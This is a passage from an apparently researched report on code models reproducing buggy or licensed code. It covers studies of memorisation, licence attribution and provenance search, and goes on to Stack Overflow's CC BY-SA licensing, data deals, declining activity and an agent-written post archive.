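Exposure to only the bug lowered the model's preference for the fix by 13 percentage points, and exposure to only the fix raised it by 5, compared with pairs where the model had seen neither version. These figures use the geometric mean. When measured by the least likely token instead, the model clearly preferred the fix in every group.

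The researchers also gave the models the code before each bug and sampled five completions. In every group, the models wrote the buggy version more often than the fix. They wrote the buggy version most often when they had seen only the bug, and having seen only the fix helped very little.

Length may explain part of this. Fixes tend to be longer than the bugs they replace, and a completion counted only if it matched exactly. If a model gives each token in either version a probability of 0.9, it writes a 10-token bug 35% of the time and a 15-token fix 21% of the time.

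The models also favoured bugs they had probably never seen, and memorisation cannot be the main reason for this. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that these bugs look natural, since programmers wrote them and often got them past tests and reviews. A model trained on programmers' code may make the same mistakes independently, so finding the same bug in a model's reply and an old forum answer does not prove that the model copied the answer.

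The effect of exposure is also uncertain because the groups contain different kinds of bug. Bugs in the bug-only group survived an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to the project), three times as many as bugs in the group where the model had seen neither version. Bugs that go unnoticed for so long may look the most natural, and a model might favour them even without having seen them. The experiment had no reference model to rule this out.

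If exposure has this effect, posting a corrected answer on Stack Overflow may do little to stop models from repeating the faulty one. Developers would have to remove the faulty answer from the training data or label it. Selecting only accepted answers would not be enough, because some are outdated.

Forum threads often identify which code is wrong, which is an advantage over the Java files in this experiment. The question may include code that fails and describe the error, and a comment may warn that an answer no longer works. A model could learn from these warnings if the developer keeps them next to the code, as in the Common Pile.

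## Naming the source and licence of generated code

Developers could also keep each author's name and licence next to the code in the training data. This would help users only if the model repeated both along with the code. Otherwise, someone would have to trace the generated code to its source.

### Asking the model for the licence

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested whether models can name the licence of code they reproduce. They first needed a way to rule out coincidence, because a model need not credit anyone for a function it writes independently. Similarly, courts with no evidence that a defendant saw the earlier work may infer copying if the two works are "strikingly similar", meaning so alike that independent creation is not a plausible explanation.

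To find out what this might mean for code, the researchers used WizardCoder, a 2023 model with public training data. They took 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 from elsewhere. The model received what comes before the body of each function, such as its name and description, and wrote the body. Text similarity alone could not separate the two groups, because the model wrote some unseen functions exactly as in the original. The researchers therefore required all four of the following:

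- The body of the original function has more than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity is above 3. This measure starts at 1 and rises with each decision, such as a condition or a loop.
- The highest of three text-similarity scores, which include BLEU and edit similarity, is above 0.6.
- The two versions have at least one identical comment.

WizardCoder's output met this standard for 24 functions from the training data and for none of the unseen ones. The researchers then repeated the test with WizardCoder and a second model on 20,000 other functions. Thirty-three outputs met the standard, all for functions in the training data. Five programmers and three software lawyers compared each of these outputs with its matching function, without knowing where the code came from. On average, they ruled out independent creation in 32 of the 33 cases.

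The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. To be sure that the unseen functions were new to the model, the researchers discarded any that resembled a function in the training data. This also removed ordinary functions that many people write in similar ways, the kind a model is most likely to match by chance. WizardCoder was also weak at programming by current standards. A stronger model might more often produce the same code and a short comment such as "open the file" without copying them.

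Even strong evidence of copying may not identify the source. In the researchers' main example, WizardCoder completed a game project's function for reading a Google spreadsheet. The game's author had adapted the function from Google's sample program, keeping the description and comments but writing a new ending. The model wrote an ending much like Google's. It had probably memorised the sample from some of the many projects that contain it, so the licence to name would be Google's, not the game's.

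#### Results for 14 models

For the main test, Xu and colleagues collected 4,187 functions from widely copied Python files that state their licence at the top. About 73% had permissive licences, which mainly require users to keep the credit and licence notice. The rest had copyleft licences, which also require adaptations to stay under the same terms. Only one function was under CC BY-SA. Whenever a model's output met the standard, the researchers asked the model for the licence.

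| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct on permissive licences | Correct on copyleft licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 (0.69%) | 81% of 26 | 0 of 3 |
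| WizardCoder-Python 13B | 27 (0.64%) | 4% of 26 | 0 of 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 (0.60%) | 82% of 22 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | – |
| CodeQwen1.5 7B | 17 (0.41%) | 24% of 17 | – |
| StarCoder2 15B | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | – |
| CodeGemma 7B | 3 (0.07%) | 33% of 3 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 (0.02%) | 0% of 1 | – |
| GLM-4 9B | 0 | – | – |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have replaced them, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do. The shares of similar outputs also don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose widely copied functions and prompted the models with the original code around them.

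Many of the correct answers could be guesses. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissive functions in the test, so a model that always gave that answer would be right about 84% of the time on permissive licences and never on copyleft ones. GPT-4o's results were almost exactly that. The researchers suspect that some companies filter out answers that reveal copyleft copying, but guessing would produce the same pattern. The models produced only 25 copyleft outputs in total, too few to decide between the two explanations. Asking for the author or project as well would make guessing much harder and would be closer to the credit that CC BY-SA requires.

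According to the researchers, the prompts included the comments at the top of each file, where the licence usually appears. If the licence was still there, a model could have read it instead of recalling it. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 37 failures make this unlikely.

The researchers also combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, in which accuracy on copyleft licences counts for four sevenths. A model with no copyleft outputs gets full marks for that part, so Llama 3 8B scored 0.71 despite failing on its only similar output, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.57.

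### Links supplied with an answer

An assistant can search the web for a source instead of relying on the model's memory. If it searches before writing, the page it finds becomes part of the prompt and can influence the reply, so a link to that page may be fair credit. If it searches after writing, the link shows only that a similar page exists.

A link to a page the assistant retrieved, or to one found afterwards, does not show what the model learned from in training. An assistant might retrieve a recent tutorial on removing duplicates from a list and then write the `dict.fromkeys` line it had already learned from thousands of older pages. Asking again without the tutorial would show whether the tutorial had changed the reply. A page found afterwards may be a copy of the page the model trained on, or an AI may have written its code.

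Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, tested the links from Gemini and Bing Copilot, which they describe as searching after writing. They requested code for 278 tasks in six programming languages, such as converting between two file formats. They set aside code so simple that a match could easily be a coincidence. Two people then checked each remaining link for code that the assistant's version probably came from. Adding up the results for the six languages gives these totals:

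| | Bing Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with non-trivial code | 175 | 173 |
| Links supplied | 1,006 | 514 |
| Links to closely similar code | 213 (21%) | 14 (3%) |
| Tasks with at least one such link | 115 (66%) | 11 (6%) |

The paper's abstract reports that 66% of Bing Copilot's links were relevant, but that figure matches the share of tasks with at least one relevant link. Only about one in five of the links led to similar code.

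Bing Copilot linked to Stack Overflow 282 times, more than to any other site. At most 76 of those links led to code similar to what it had written. When it wrote encryption code in PHP, two of its eight links led to similar code, one on Stack Overflow and one on GitHub. Comparing the dates of the two pages could show which came first.

Gemini often gave links only after a follow-up question about where to find more information. When the researchers asked for its sources instead, it often replied that it had written the code itself.

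An assistant can discard irrelevant links by comparing the code on each page with the code it generated. *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension for GitHub Copilot that does this and also reports a licence. In one test, the search returned 278 links, of which people judged only 29 highly relevant. Keeping only pages that matched at least half of the generated code's lines raised the share of relevant links to 88%, and a threshold of 80% raised it to 100%. Nobody knows how many true sources the search missed, because there is no list to check against.

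The extension found a licence for 109 of the 278 links, but six of those licences were wrong. The errors often came from pages whose stated licence covered the text but not the code. For Stack Overflow, the extension always reports version 4.0 of CC BY-SA, although older posts carry earlier versions.

### Searching a collection by fingerprint

If the training data is public, software can search it directly, but quickly finding code that has been slightly changed is difficult. *Winnowing*, a method that universities use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments, reduces each file to a small set of numbers called fingerprints. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues compared winnowing with a faster alternative in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026).

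Take the line `return x*x+1`. The software first removes spaces and comments, which leaves `returnx*x+1`. It then cuts this into overlapping pieces of five characters and converts each piece into a number with a fixed formula, called a hash function. The numbers here are invented to keep them short:

| Piece | `retur` | `eturn` | `turnx` | `urnx*` | `rnx*x` | `nx*x+` | `x*x+1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
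| Number | 77 | 42 | 17 | 98 | 50 | 63 | 8 |

Next, the software takes four neighbouring numbers at a time and keeps the smallest. The first four are 77, 42, 17 and 98, so it keeps 17. The smallest number in the next two groups is also 17, and in the last group (98, 50, 63 and 8) it is 8. The line's fingerprints are therefore 17 and 8.

Any two files that share a run of eight characters will have at least one fingerprint in common. Eight characters contain four neighbouring pieces, and the smallest of the four numbers is the same in both files. To compare whole files with sets of fingerprints $A$ and $B$, the software calculates the Jaccard similarity:

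$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Renaming `x` to `n` would change every piece except the first two, so the line would lose both fingerprints. Longer code has many pieces without the renamed variable, so it keeps more of its fingerprints.

#### Why the search slows down

To search a collection, the software keeps a list of the files containing each fingerprint, and these lists grow with the collection. Gurioli and colleagues used a hash function with 65,536 possible values, so if a billion files had 100 fingerprints each, the average list would contain about 1.5 million files. In their measurements, search time grew roughly as $N^{1.06}$ for $N$ files, so searching a billion files would take about 17,000 times as long as searching 100,000.

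Their alternative, HybridSourceTracker, first uses embeddings to narrow the search. The researchers trained a model to give a fragment of code an embedding close to that of the full file it came from. A database links each embedding to similar ones, so a search can move from neighbour to neighbour without checking them all. Search time grows with the logarithm of the number of files, so searching a billion files takes only about 1.8 times as long as searching 100,000. Winnowing then ranks the 100 closest files, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds. The researchers expect a search of billions of files to take less than a second, but this is an extrapolation.

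They tested accuracy on 100,000 pieces of code, with fragments of different lengths as queries. In about half of the tests, they gave some of the names in the fragment random replacements. A search scores 1 if the true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. The table shows the average as a percentage:

| Fragment length in tokens | Average lines | Winnowing | Embeddings | Both |
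|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 2.2 | 46.0 | 21.9 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 | 11.4 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 240 | 19.4 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 98.2 |
| 480 | 30.6 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Winnowing alone works better for very short fragments, because the 100 candidates chosen using embeddings often don't include the true source. Many Stack Overflow answers contain only a line or two of code, and none of these methods reliably traces fragments that short.

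OLMoTrace, an existing tool, can search 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for exact matches. It scored only 44.3 on 60-token fragments with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

The system would probably do worse on model-generated code than these scores suggest. The researchers took every query from a file in the collection, so each one had a true source there. Generated code may have no single source, but the system would still return its closest candidates. In a collection of billions of files, a popular snippet would also have many copies, and the one ranked first might not be the original.

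The method would suit The Stack v2, which records a permanent identifier for each file, leading to its repository and history.

### Filters and notices in coding assistants

Current coding assistants search public code instead of a model's training data. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), Copilot gained an optional filter in June 2022 that blocked suggestions matching at least 150 characters of public code, ignoring spaces. Xu and colleagues recount that in October 2022 a programmer complained that Copilot still produced large chunks of his code with the filter on. Copilot's documentation now states that the filter also hides near matches.

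Users can instead allow matching suggestions and get a notice that links to the matching files and any licences found. When a suggestion appears as a programmer types, the notice comes only after the programmer accepts it unchanged. GitHub says each search for matches uses an index of billions of files and has a time limit of 10 to 20 milliseconds.

The index, which GitHub refreshes every few months, covers only public GitHub repositories, so Copilot can detect a copied Stack Overflow answer only if someone has also pasted it into one of them. The notice would link to that repository and give its licence, which may not mention the person who wrote the answer. Many answers, like the `dict.fromkeys` line, are also too short to trigger a notice.

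A notice can also suggest an obligation that doesn't exist. GitHub's example uses FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces some numbers with words. Thousands of students have written nearly the same loop, but the notice lists one matching file under the GPL, a copyleft licence, and another with no known licence.

The notices matter to companies partly because GitHub promises to cover certain legal claims against its business customers. The promise applies if customers use the filter or, when they allow matches, comply with the licences in the notices.

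Copilot's coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, cannot block matches. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that they appear in the agent's session log even when the user has chosen to block them. A user who reads only the finished code will miss the credit.

Amazon's assistant, Q Developer, has a similar log. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the log records the licence, source and matching fragment for each suggestion a user accepts. Free and paid users can both suppress suggestions that match public code, but only paid users get legal protection.

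### Wrong licences in the training data

All of these notices depend on correct licence records. Dataset builders often choose code by the licence of the whole repository, although its files may come from several places. *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code* (Popescu, 2025), a thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how much copyleft code gets past this check.

Popescu downloaded about 35 million files from GitHub repositories with strong copyleft licences (versions of the GPL and AGPL). He calculated a hash for each file, looked for the same hash in six training sets with 514 million files in total, and found 38 million exact matches. He also searched the comments at the top of the training files for copyleft licences.

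| Training set | Files | Exact matches with copyleft repositories | Files with a copyleft notice at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 262.7 million | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 million | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 million | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 million | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 million | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | 18.0 million | 22.8% | 4.6% |

The builders of The Stack and RedPajama tried to include only permissively licensed code. Both datasets contain few files with copyleft notices, but about as many exact matches as GitHub-Code, which had no such filter. Another 11 million files across the six datasets have opening comments that restrict copying in other ways, such as by calling the code confidential.

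The 38 million matches don't measure the number of licence violations. A copyleft project may lawfully include a file that someone else first published under a permissive licence, and that file would count as a match. The total also counts a file once for each training set that contains it. But Popescu searched only a sample of copyleft repositories and would have missed any file with even one changed character.

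In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) used World of Code, an archive of the history of nearly all public repositories, to look for the original source of the 583 million files in The Stack v2. About 90 million also appeared in other projects, and for 61 million of these, the earliest copy was in a different project from the one named in the dataset. Around 2.9 million files came from projects with restrictive licences, but the dataset listed them as permissive or unlicensed. That is 0.5% of all the files, compared with 6.1% of matches in the original Stack, although the two datasets differ.

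Copying between projects usually leaves no formal record. In *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) found that only 2.43% of the copying they detected would show up in projects' declared lists of outside software. They judged 39.4% of the combinations of projects to be at risk of breaking a licence, often because a licence was missing or unclear.

Pasted snippets are harder to find than copied files. If a programmer pastes twelve lines from Stack Overflow into a 300-line file in a permissively licensed repository, a filter that checks the repository's licence will keep the file. The file's hash won't match anything on Stack Overflow, because the other 288 lines are different, and its commit history begins with the programmer who pasted the answer. Unless that programmer added a comment naming the source, the answer appears in the training data as permissively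 licensed code by someone else.

Checking each file for its own licence notice would not help either, since people who paste a snippet rarely paste its licence with it. The builders of The Stack v2 did check individual files, and Xu and colleagues suggest this as a reason why StarCoder2, which was trained on that data, produced no code strikingly similar to copyleft code. But StarCoder2 produced only 13 outputs strikingly similar to any existing code. Across all 14 models, 25 of 435 such outputs resembled copyleft code. At that rate, there would be a 46% chance of seeing none among 13.

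## Stack Overflow's licence, its data deals and its contributors

A developer who traces a snippet to the right Stack Overflow answer still has to work out their obligations to its author. The author owns the copyright, the public can use the answer under CC BY-SA, and Stack Overflow may have broader permission under its terms of service.

### Who holds which rights

Contributors keep the copyright in what they post. The licence they give is non-exclusive, so someone who answers a question can also put the same explanation in a book, or let a company use it without credit. They cannot take the CC BY-SA licence back from people who follow it. Its version depends on the date, according to Stack Overflow's *What is the license for the content I post?*

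| Date of contribution (UTC) | Licence |
|---|---|
| Before 8 April 2011 | CC BY-SA 2.5 |
| 8 April 2011 to 1 May 2018 | CC BY-SA 3.0 |
| From 2 May 2018 | CC BY-SA 4.0 |

Each post's timeline shows which licence version applies to each revision. Suppose Ben asked a question in 2016, and Ana answered it that year and rewrote her answer in 2019. Ben's question and Ana's original answer are under version 3.0, and her rewritten answer is under 4.0. The difference can matter in a dispute, because any breach ends the licence automatically under 3.0. Under 4.0 the licence also ends, but it is restored if the reuser fixes the breach within 30 days of discovering it.

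Stack Overflow's *Attribution Required* (2009) sets out what the company counts as proper credit. A page that republishes Ben's question and Ana's answer would need a line such as this:

"How do I remove duplicates from a list?" Asked by Ben (CC BY-SA 3.0) and answered by Ana (CC BY-SA 4.0) on Stack Overflow.

Stack Overflow's attribution list requires the title to link to the original question and each author's name to link to that person's profile. The links must lead directly to the site, work without JavaScript and not be marked for search engines to ignore. The list doesn't require naming the licence, but CC BY-SA does, along with a note of any changes to the text. Version 4.0 is more flexible about authors' names, because a link to a page with the required details can be enough where that is reasonable. A chatbot might therefore satisfy the licence, though not Stack Overflow's list,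 with one link to the thread.

Stack Overflow's own rights are less clear. In the terms that applied in April 2023, contributors license their posts to the company under CC BY-SA 4.0 and also grant it a perpetual right to copy, distribute and "commercially exploit" them. Some contributors read the second grant as a separate licence that frees the company from giving credit. Others think it only lets the company keep using posts that their authors have removed, still on CC BY-SA terms. The wording partly supports both views, because it restricts the right to what is "reasonably necessary" for certain purposes but lists those purposes "without limitation".

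Until about 2018, the terms gave the company a narrower right to use posts "in order to provide the Services". If that wording still applies to posts from those years, it probably covers more than half of the site's questions.

### When the licence conditions apply

Creative Commons, the non-profit that wrote the CC BY-SA licence, explains in its guide to AI training that developers need not follow the licence's conditions if the law already allows their use. The dispute is over whether the law allows training without a licence.

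The argument that training needs no permission rests partly on what a model takes from a text. Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) describes training as a way of finding facts, ideas and general patterns, which copyright does not protect. But the software has to copy the posts first, and courts and policymakers have largely accepted that this is legally reproduction. The argument therefore also relies on exceptions to copyright, such as fair use in the United States and the text-mining exceptions in Europe. A developer covered by one of these exceptions does not have to credit contributors for training on their posts or release the model under an open licence.

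Others argue that these exceptions are narrower than developers assume. A court may ask how the developer obtained the data, what the model is for, and whether the developer tried to stop it from repeating protected text. American courts have ruled both ways. Hollich, in *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a 2026 talk for Creative Commons, contrasts *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where training on books counted as fair use, with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where copying legal material to build a rival research tool did not.

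Memorisation also weakens the claim that a model contains only patterns. Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can use them to test for memorisation, as Hayes and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues did. Creative Commons is therefore too pessimistic when it says that the only way to know whether a model has memorised something is to find outputs substantially similar to the original. But outsiders usually cannot see these probabilities in commercial chatbots, so a contributor with a complaint would still need to find a reply that matches their post.

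Even if training does need permission, CC BY-SA grants it. The duties to give credit and to release adaptations under the same licence (share-alike) begin only when someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly. A company that copies the whole archive to its own servers and trains a model there has not yet shared anything. The table shows what follows at each step:

| What the developer does | If training needs no permission | If training needs permission |
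|---|---|---|
| Copies posts privately and trains on them | No conditions | The licence allows it, with no conditions yet |
| Publishes the model's parameters | No conditions, unless they contain protected text | Credit and share-alike, if the model counts as an adaptation |
| Shows users a reply that repeats protected text | Credit, unless an exception covers the reply | Credit, unless an exception covers the reply |
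| Shows users a reply that adapts protected text | Credit and share-alike, unless an exception covers the reply | Credit and share-alike, unless an exception covers the reply |

The last two rows are the same in both columns, so Ana can claim credit for a copied answer without winning the argument about training, although she would have to show that the copied part is protected. Oddly, the second row means that the licence poses more risk to developers who publish their models than to those who keep them secret.

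For developers who want to follow the licence regardless, Creative Commons suggests crediting the training data with a link to the source of the dataset and, ideally, linking to any particular work an assistant retrieves while answering. Share-alike requires much more, because the developer would have to publish the model or its outputs under the same licence as the posts. Creative Commons warns that this guidance assumes the strictest reading of the law and probably goes beyond what the law requires. Meeting the share-alike condition may also be impossible if the model was also trained on code under version 2 of the GPL, since neither licence lets a developer release an adaptation under the other.

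Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) argues that copyright law often permits training, so licence conditions have limited application to it. Creative Commons had written its advice on choosing a licence for reuse by people, so it reviewed that advice in 2026 and decided that it still held, according to its *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, posted that September. Its *CC License Guidance* recommends the most flexible licence that suits the author's goals, because a stricter one may deter human readers without stopping AI developers. People who want a guarantee against AI use have to keep their work private.

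This is an informed opinion from an organisation that exists to promote sharing, and courts in some countries may disagree with it. Stack Overflow contributors can't act on most of the advice because the site chooses the licence for them.

### Selling access and selling permission

When Stack Overflow (2009) released its first data dump, it said it had always meant to give the content back to the community. Its main worry was privacy. In 2006, AOL had published supposedly anonymous search records that journalists traced to real people, so Stack Overflow asked a user, Greg Hewgill, to help test the files before release.

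By April 2023, Stack Overflow planned to charge AI developers for training data. Archive Team's *Stack Exchange* records that the regular data dump failed to appear that June. After complaints, the company brought the dump back and promised not to restrict or charge community members.

Two deals followed in 2024. On 29 February, Stack Overflow (2024) announced that Google Cloud would use a new service, OverflowAPI, to bring its answers into Gemini for Google Cloud, an assistant for programmers. Stack Overflow also chose Google Cloud to host its public site. The assistant had already been trained on public information and code, according to the announcement, so this deal was largely about retrieving answers.

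In *API Partnership with Stack Overflow*, published on 6 May 2024, OpenAI said it would use OverflowAPI to improve its models and would show Stack Overflow's knowledge directly in ChatGPT. It promised attribution "to the Stack Overflow community" but did not mention individual authors. In 2009, Stack Overflow had asked for credit to the website "and more importantly, to the individuals" who wrote the posts.

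*OpenAI and Stack Overflow*, an article from the news site The Stack (unrelated to the code dataset of the same name), describes OverflowAPI as a subscription to Stack Overflow's public data for training and fine-tuning models. CC BY-SA allows commercial use, so the company can charge for an up-to-date, well-organised copy of text that anyone may reuse.

Selling copyright permission, by contrast, would mean permitting a customer to use the posts without following the licence's conditions. Ana can grant that permission for her own answer, but Stack Overflow can do so only if its terms give it a separate licence and let it pass that licence on. The terms from 2023 allow the company to distribute and exploit posts but do not expressly mention letting others do so without credit. The older terms did mention letting others use the posts, but for the purpose of providing the service.

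The benefit of subscribing therefore depends on unsettled law. If training needs no copyright permission, the subscriber is paying for convenience and a good relationship with Stack Overflow. If it does, the subscriber has the same CC BY-SA licence as everyone else, with the same duties, unless Stack Overflow can grant further rights. Neither announcement mentions copyright permission.

Stack Exchange can also control access through its *Acceptable Use Policy*, which bars automated collection for any use that violates the company's terms or the content licence. If the licence is the only objection to a crawler, applying the policy still requires deciding whether training needs permission.

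By October 2026, Stack Overflow was advertising a product named Stack Data Licensing in its blog's menu, which appears above posts such as *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The product may include copyright permission, as its name suggests, or only access to the data, since businesses use "data licence" for both.

### Protests and the data dump

The OpenAI deal angered some contributors. Unable to delete their answers, they replaced the text with protest messages. One user said that moderators restored the posts within an hour and suspended the account for seven days, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that moderators said posts are part of a collective work and that they delete posts only in exceptional cases.

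A thread loses much of its value if an answer disappears and the comments on it remain. That is a reason to forbid deletion, but it does not make the company the owner of the answer. The protesters had little legal power either, because they had already given the public a lasting licence. Deleting a post would not have removed it from old data dumps or from models already trained on them. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* judged in July 2024 that such protests had had little effect.

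That month, Stack Exchange put the data dump behind a login and added the condition against training language models. The last release before the change went to the Internet Archive in April 2024. According to heise online, the company mainly wanted model developers to follow its guidelines on socially responsible AI. The only stated penalty is that Stack Overflow can refuse future downloads to someone who distributes the file for training.

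At first, users also had to download the data separately for each site. A participant quoted in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* compared the new system to "potholes and speedbumps" rather than a brick wall.

It is doubtful that the licence allows the condition. CC BY-SA 4.0 grants rights that include commercial reuse, and it forbids people who pass on a work from adding terms that restrict those rights. If Stack Overflow distributes the posts only under CC BY-SA, the condition may breach that licence. If it has its own separate licence, it has more freedom to attach conditions to its downloads. In either case, a developer who uses a volunteer's copy has made no promise to Stack Overflow. Such copies now include posts up to at least March 2026.

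### The fall in new questions

Stack Overflow users asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026, according to *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Its figures come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the network's database. Users asked 1,072 questions in June 2026, the smallest total for any full month except July 2008, when the site was in private testing and had four questions.

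| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.18 million |
| 2018 | 1.88 million |
| 2020 | 1.85 million |
| 2022 | 1.34 million |
| 2023 | 790,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 110,000 |

Da Silva and colleagues' figure for the five months before ChatGPT averages about 135,000 questions a month, while Huxiu's total for 2022 averages 112,000. Counts can differ because some include questions that the site has since deleted. A gap of this size would not change the overall picture.

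Stack Overflow's decline began well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Huxiu links the decline to stricter moderation from 2014, when Stack Overflow began to close duplicate and unsuitable questions more readily. In a 2022 sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% were closed, went unanswered or received a negative score without explanation.

The earlier trend cannot account for the later collapse, however. Between 2020 and 2022, the yearly total fell by about 15% a year. Had it continued at that rate, the total for 2025 would have been

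$$1.34 \times \left(\frac{1.34}{1.85}\right)^{3/2} \approx 0.83 \text{ million}$$

The actual total was 110,000. If the slower decline from 2016 to 2022 had continued, the total would have been about 1.05 million. Neither calculation proves that AI caused the whole gap, but any other cause would have to be large and have started at about the same time.

Better causal evidence covers only the first few months after ChatGPT's release. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs that posts fell by 25% soon after the release. The estimate comes from comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. A general loss of interest in forums should have affected these sites as well.

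Coding assistants built into editors probably added to the fall, because a programmer who gets help there does not have to write up the problem for strangers. Stack Overflow attributes the fall to people taking simple questions to AI tools, according to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). In its October 2026 retrospective, Stack Overflow says the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Use of AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

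Huxiu reports that about 75% of respondents to the 2025 survey said they would ask a person when they did not trust an AI's answer, which hints at demand for human help. Most of them evidently do not ask on Stack Overflow, and a colleague's reply in a private chat does not become part of a public archive.

Kenny Ching, of the University of Auckland's business school, followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that from 2022 those with high reputations left at an increasing rate. Ching attributes this to their expertise no longer standing out from a chatbot's answers. They may also be leaving because people who enjoy answering questions have less to do on a site that receives few.

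### Posts written by agents

In June 2026, the company opened a public test of Stack Overflow for Agents, an archive that AI coding agents can search and add to. According to Tech Times, an agent first searches for an existing solution to its problem. If it finds none and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, such as a question or a short lesson. Software checks the code, and the person who runs the agent reviews the draft before publication. Other agents and developers can then report whether the solution worked.

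Each agent's access is tied to its operator's Stack Overflow account, so a reader can hold a person responsible for a bad post. Hollich explains that the US Copyright Office requires human authorship and judges AI-assisted work case by case. A post that an agent wrote and a person only approved may therefore have no copyright, and a CC BY-SA notice on it would have no copyright to license. An agent might also draft a post from a memorised answer. The archive would then credit the agent's operator for someone else's work, and the checks on whether the code runs would not reveal the mistake.

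### Proposals for exchange

Stack Overflow's existing deals pay the company, while its contributors work for free. Fono and colleagues propose that AI developers instead compensate forums with good questions. They rule out money because volunteers may stop contributing if they think others are profiting from their work, and because a forum that depends on a developer's payments may start to serve that developer's interests.

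Under the proposal, a developer collects questions that its model handles badly and submits up to 100 of them each week. The forum uses its own criteria to choose at most 50 to publish, and people answer them. The developer gets expert answers to train on, and the forum gets traffic. The forum does not have to reveal how it chooses, and the developer does not have to expose its model's weaknesses by revealing the full list.

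To simulate this, the researchers used real questions from five Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow, posted between July 2024 and July 2025. They measured a question's value to the developer by its *perplexity*, which is high when the model finds the text hard to predict. For the first 64 tokens of a question, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{64}\sum_{t=1}^{64} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

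A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The forum's measure of a question's value was its number of views. Perplexity and views were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.06, so a list of the questions with the highest perplexity would contain few of the most viewed ones.

A developer can do better by learning from rejections. In the simulation, it estimated the probability $\hat{\pi}(q)$ that the forum would accept question $q$, and ranked questions by

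$$u_G(q) \times \hat{\pi}(q)$$

where $u_G(q)$ is the perplexity. A question with a perplexity of 900 and a 10% chance of acceptance scores 90, so it ranks below one with a perplexity of 300 and a 50% chance, which scores 150.

The researchers compared the results with an ideal arrangement in which both sides share all their information and choose the questions together. Finding the best possible choice would take too much computation, so they tried several approximate methods and used the highest result for each side. The ranges cover three models, Pythia 6.9B from 2023 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B from 2024:

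| How the developer chooses questions | Forum's share of its ideal value | Developer's share of its ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.0–37.4% | 13.5–15.6% |
| Highest perplexity | 24.8–30.9% | 38.0–49.9% |
| Perplexity times chance of acceptance | 58.9–69.6% | 51.0–63.0% |

Taking the forum's preferences into account helped both the forum and the developer. The developer benefited because the forum had rejected so many of the questions with the highest perplexity.

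The simulation gives little evidence about whether the answers would improve a model, because nobody wrote new answers or trained a model on them. High perplexity can come from an unusual error message or bad spelling as well as from a gap in the model's knowledge. Fono and colleagues assume that moderation keeps such cases rare, but questions taken from private chats would not have been moderated. The view counts also come from questions asked by people who needed an answer, and volunteers may be less willing to help a company's model.

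Fifty questions a week would be about 217 a month, equal to a sixth of the new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026. The site would become noticeably busier, but its volunteers would do a larger share of their work for AI developers. Their answers would presumably still be licensed under CC BY-SA, so the exchange would not settle whether the developer owes them credit.

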